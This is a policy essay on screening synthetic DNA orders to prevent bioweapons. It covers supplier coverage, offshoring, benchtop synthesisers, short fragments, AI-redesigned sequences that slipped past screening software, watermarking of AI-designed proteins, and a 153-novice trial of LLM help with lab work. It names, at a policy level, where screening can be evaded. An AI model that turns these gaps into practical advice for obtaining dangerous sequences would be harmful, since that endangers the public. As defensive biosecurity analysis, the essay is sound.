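Raising screening coverage from 20 to 50 per cent hardly lowers the chance of success for an attacker who can try three times, but raising it from 50 to 80 per cent lowers it much more. Reporting refused orders matters at least as much as coverage. If the first refusal leads the police to the attacker, the attacker gets only one try (the first column of results), and at 80 per cent coverage the chance of success falls from 63 to 28 per cent.

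The calculation fails if attackers know which suppliers don't screen, because they need only one such supplier. IFP therefore wants to keep attackers unsure which suppliers screen. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where LoJack was introduced, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did.

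The comparison with car theft is weaker than it looks, because a thief has to take the cars that are on the street, while a DNA buyer has time to compare suppliers. The new American policy may also make it easier to guess which suppliers don't screen, since researchers with federal grants need to know which ones are certified and an attacker could probably find out too. Suppliers without a certificate may still screen orders, but an attacker would have reason to try them first.

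### The same escape routes as for drug chemicals

*Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) points out that suppliers that skip the checks can attract customers by being cheaper and faster. This gives every supplier a reason to screen less. Drug regulators faced a similar problem with careless chemical companies, and the closures of 1995 and 2007 suggest that shutting down one bad supplier can have a large effect. Outside the grant system, regulators do not yet have the power to shut down a DNA supplier.

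A larger problem is that buyers can move their orders to other countries. The United States has about 25 per cent of gene-length suppliers, the EU 11 per cent and China 33 per cent. If the United States and the EU required all their suppliers to screen, the rules would cover 36 per cent of the world's suppliers. Adding China would raise that to 69 per cent, and about a third of the remaining suppliers would still have to screen voluntarily to meet IFP's target. Without China, the target could not be met even if every other supplier screened.

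Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that requirements for access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Although this is only one example, the incentive should apply to any supplier that sells to American universities, but it doesn't apply to suppliers without such customers.

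Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the user's own laboratory, without an outside supplier. The American policy requires new machines to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy these back or exchange them, but they don't have to.

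Like downloaded models, DNA synthesizers already sold are not controlled by later rules, but they wear out and can't be copied for free. There are still few of them, and they make shorter sequences than commercial suppliers do. If manufacturers build in screening before the machines improve, those without it may never become an important source of DNA. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) reports that nobody seems to be working on this full-time.

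Short pieces of DNA are another gap in screening, because their purpose is harder to identify than a whole gene's and up to five times as many companies make them. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that the American screening minimum of 50 nucleotides still leaves room for evasion. Some tools can screen pieces of 30 nucleotides, but to notice a suspicious pattern of orders across several companies, those companies would have to share their records, much as Australian pharmacies did in Project STOP. Work on a shared system for DNA orders has only begun.

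### Sequences that are not on any list

Screening orders against a list of dangerous sequences can miss altered versions of them. In a study published in *Science*, researchers found that AI protein design tools from around 2023 could rewrite sequences of concern so that screening software failed to detect them. The software's makers have since patched it. When researchers made a few harmless proteins that AI had rewritten in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. A rewritten sequence that evades screening may therefore not work, though design tools are likely to get better at preserving function.

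Suppliers also receive orders for sequences unlike anything in nature. NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture* describes the current response as a patchwork of case-by-case decisions, and proposes that designers attach standard information about a sequence to the order. Some developers are working on software that predicts a sequence's biological function instead of looking for a similar sequence on a list. This resembles the class-wide control of fentanyl, except that the software's predictions may be wrong.

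NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, which hides a mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A supplier could recognise the mark and look more closely at the order. This is still a proof of concept, and it would again depend on which model was used. Someone could use an open design tool that doesn't add the mark, so a missing mark could not show that an order was safe.

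### A trial with 153 novices

How much this check matters depends on how far AI advice gets someone who has the materials. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in the summer of 2025, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

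Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented making a virus, using harmless stand-ins. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. When the task was keeping cells alive, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

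The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few participants actually finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of the time, but not against a moderate one.

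The models ran without the classifiers that providers normally use to block dangerous biology requests. The AI group therefore had roughly the same help as someone misusing an equally capable open model, and 95 per cent of its members still failed. Monitoring novices' biology requests in mid-2025 probably could not have prevented much harm, because the models added little to what the internet already offered.

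Most participants got stuck on the laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells better than text does. The organisers had supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, including the DNA. A real attacker would have to obtain all of these without attracting attention and then combine the separate steps into one project. But an attacker could also take longer than eight weeks or already have some training, and the trial did not test what AI adds for a trained biologist.

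Stronger models could change the result. The models participants used often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models make fewer such mistakes. People are also getting better at using AI. In the trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Companies were already cautious when the trial took place. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Writers at IFP, which helped pay for the trial, expect it to be the last of its kind to find no effect.

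Automation might remove the need for hands-on laboratory skill, though better advice would not. Companies already run experiments for clients, and robots do most of the work in some laboratories. A customer who can send instructions to such a laboratory needs less skill, so the main obstacle would be obtaining materials and services.

### What could make DNA screening last

Synthetic DNA gets used up, as drug chemicals do, and a failed experiment may require another order. If regulators correct a mistake in the rules or add a sequence to the screening list, the change still applies to anyone who has to buy again.

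The market also has few suppliers because long DNA is difficult to make accurately, and that difficulty is a better basis for a control than an AI company's temporary lead. The checks are only a small burden on lawful customers, so governments have less reason to abandon them than to abandon the restrictions on cold medicine.

But synthetic DNA is also a chokepoint, and alternatives to it already exist. Gronvall points out that there are many ways to alter a pathogen without making its DNA from scratch. Someone who obtains a live pathogen needs far less synthetic DNA, so IFP considers collections of live pathogens a comparably important place for controls. Monrad and colleagues, who have spent years promoting screening, conceded in November 2026 that screening gene-length orders was already insufficient by itself because of new techniques. They also said that AI agents may make many current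 screening methods inadequate unless they are repaired further. They still expect the repairs to work, but are prepared to give screening a lower priority if they don't.

Sentinel Bio has responded by starting a programme on other physical chokepoints, including live pathogens and companies that run experiments for clients. Several controls are harder to avoid than one, unless a single workaround avoids them all.

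It will be hard to tell whether these checks work. IFP knows of no case in which someone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so researchers have no equivalent of the hospital admissions and drug prices that showed when the chemical controls began to fail. Regulators will have to rely on test orders, which measure whether suppliers catch a dangerous request but not how many people the checks deter.

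Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against both natural and deliberate pandemics. Like repairs to vulnerable software, these measures don't depend on finding the attacker first. But they are slow, and even during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had the fastest vaccine rollout in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.
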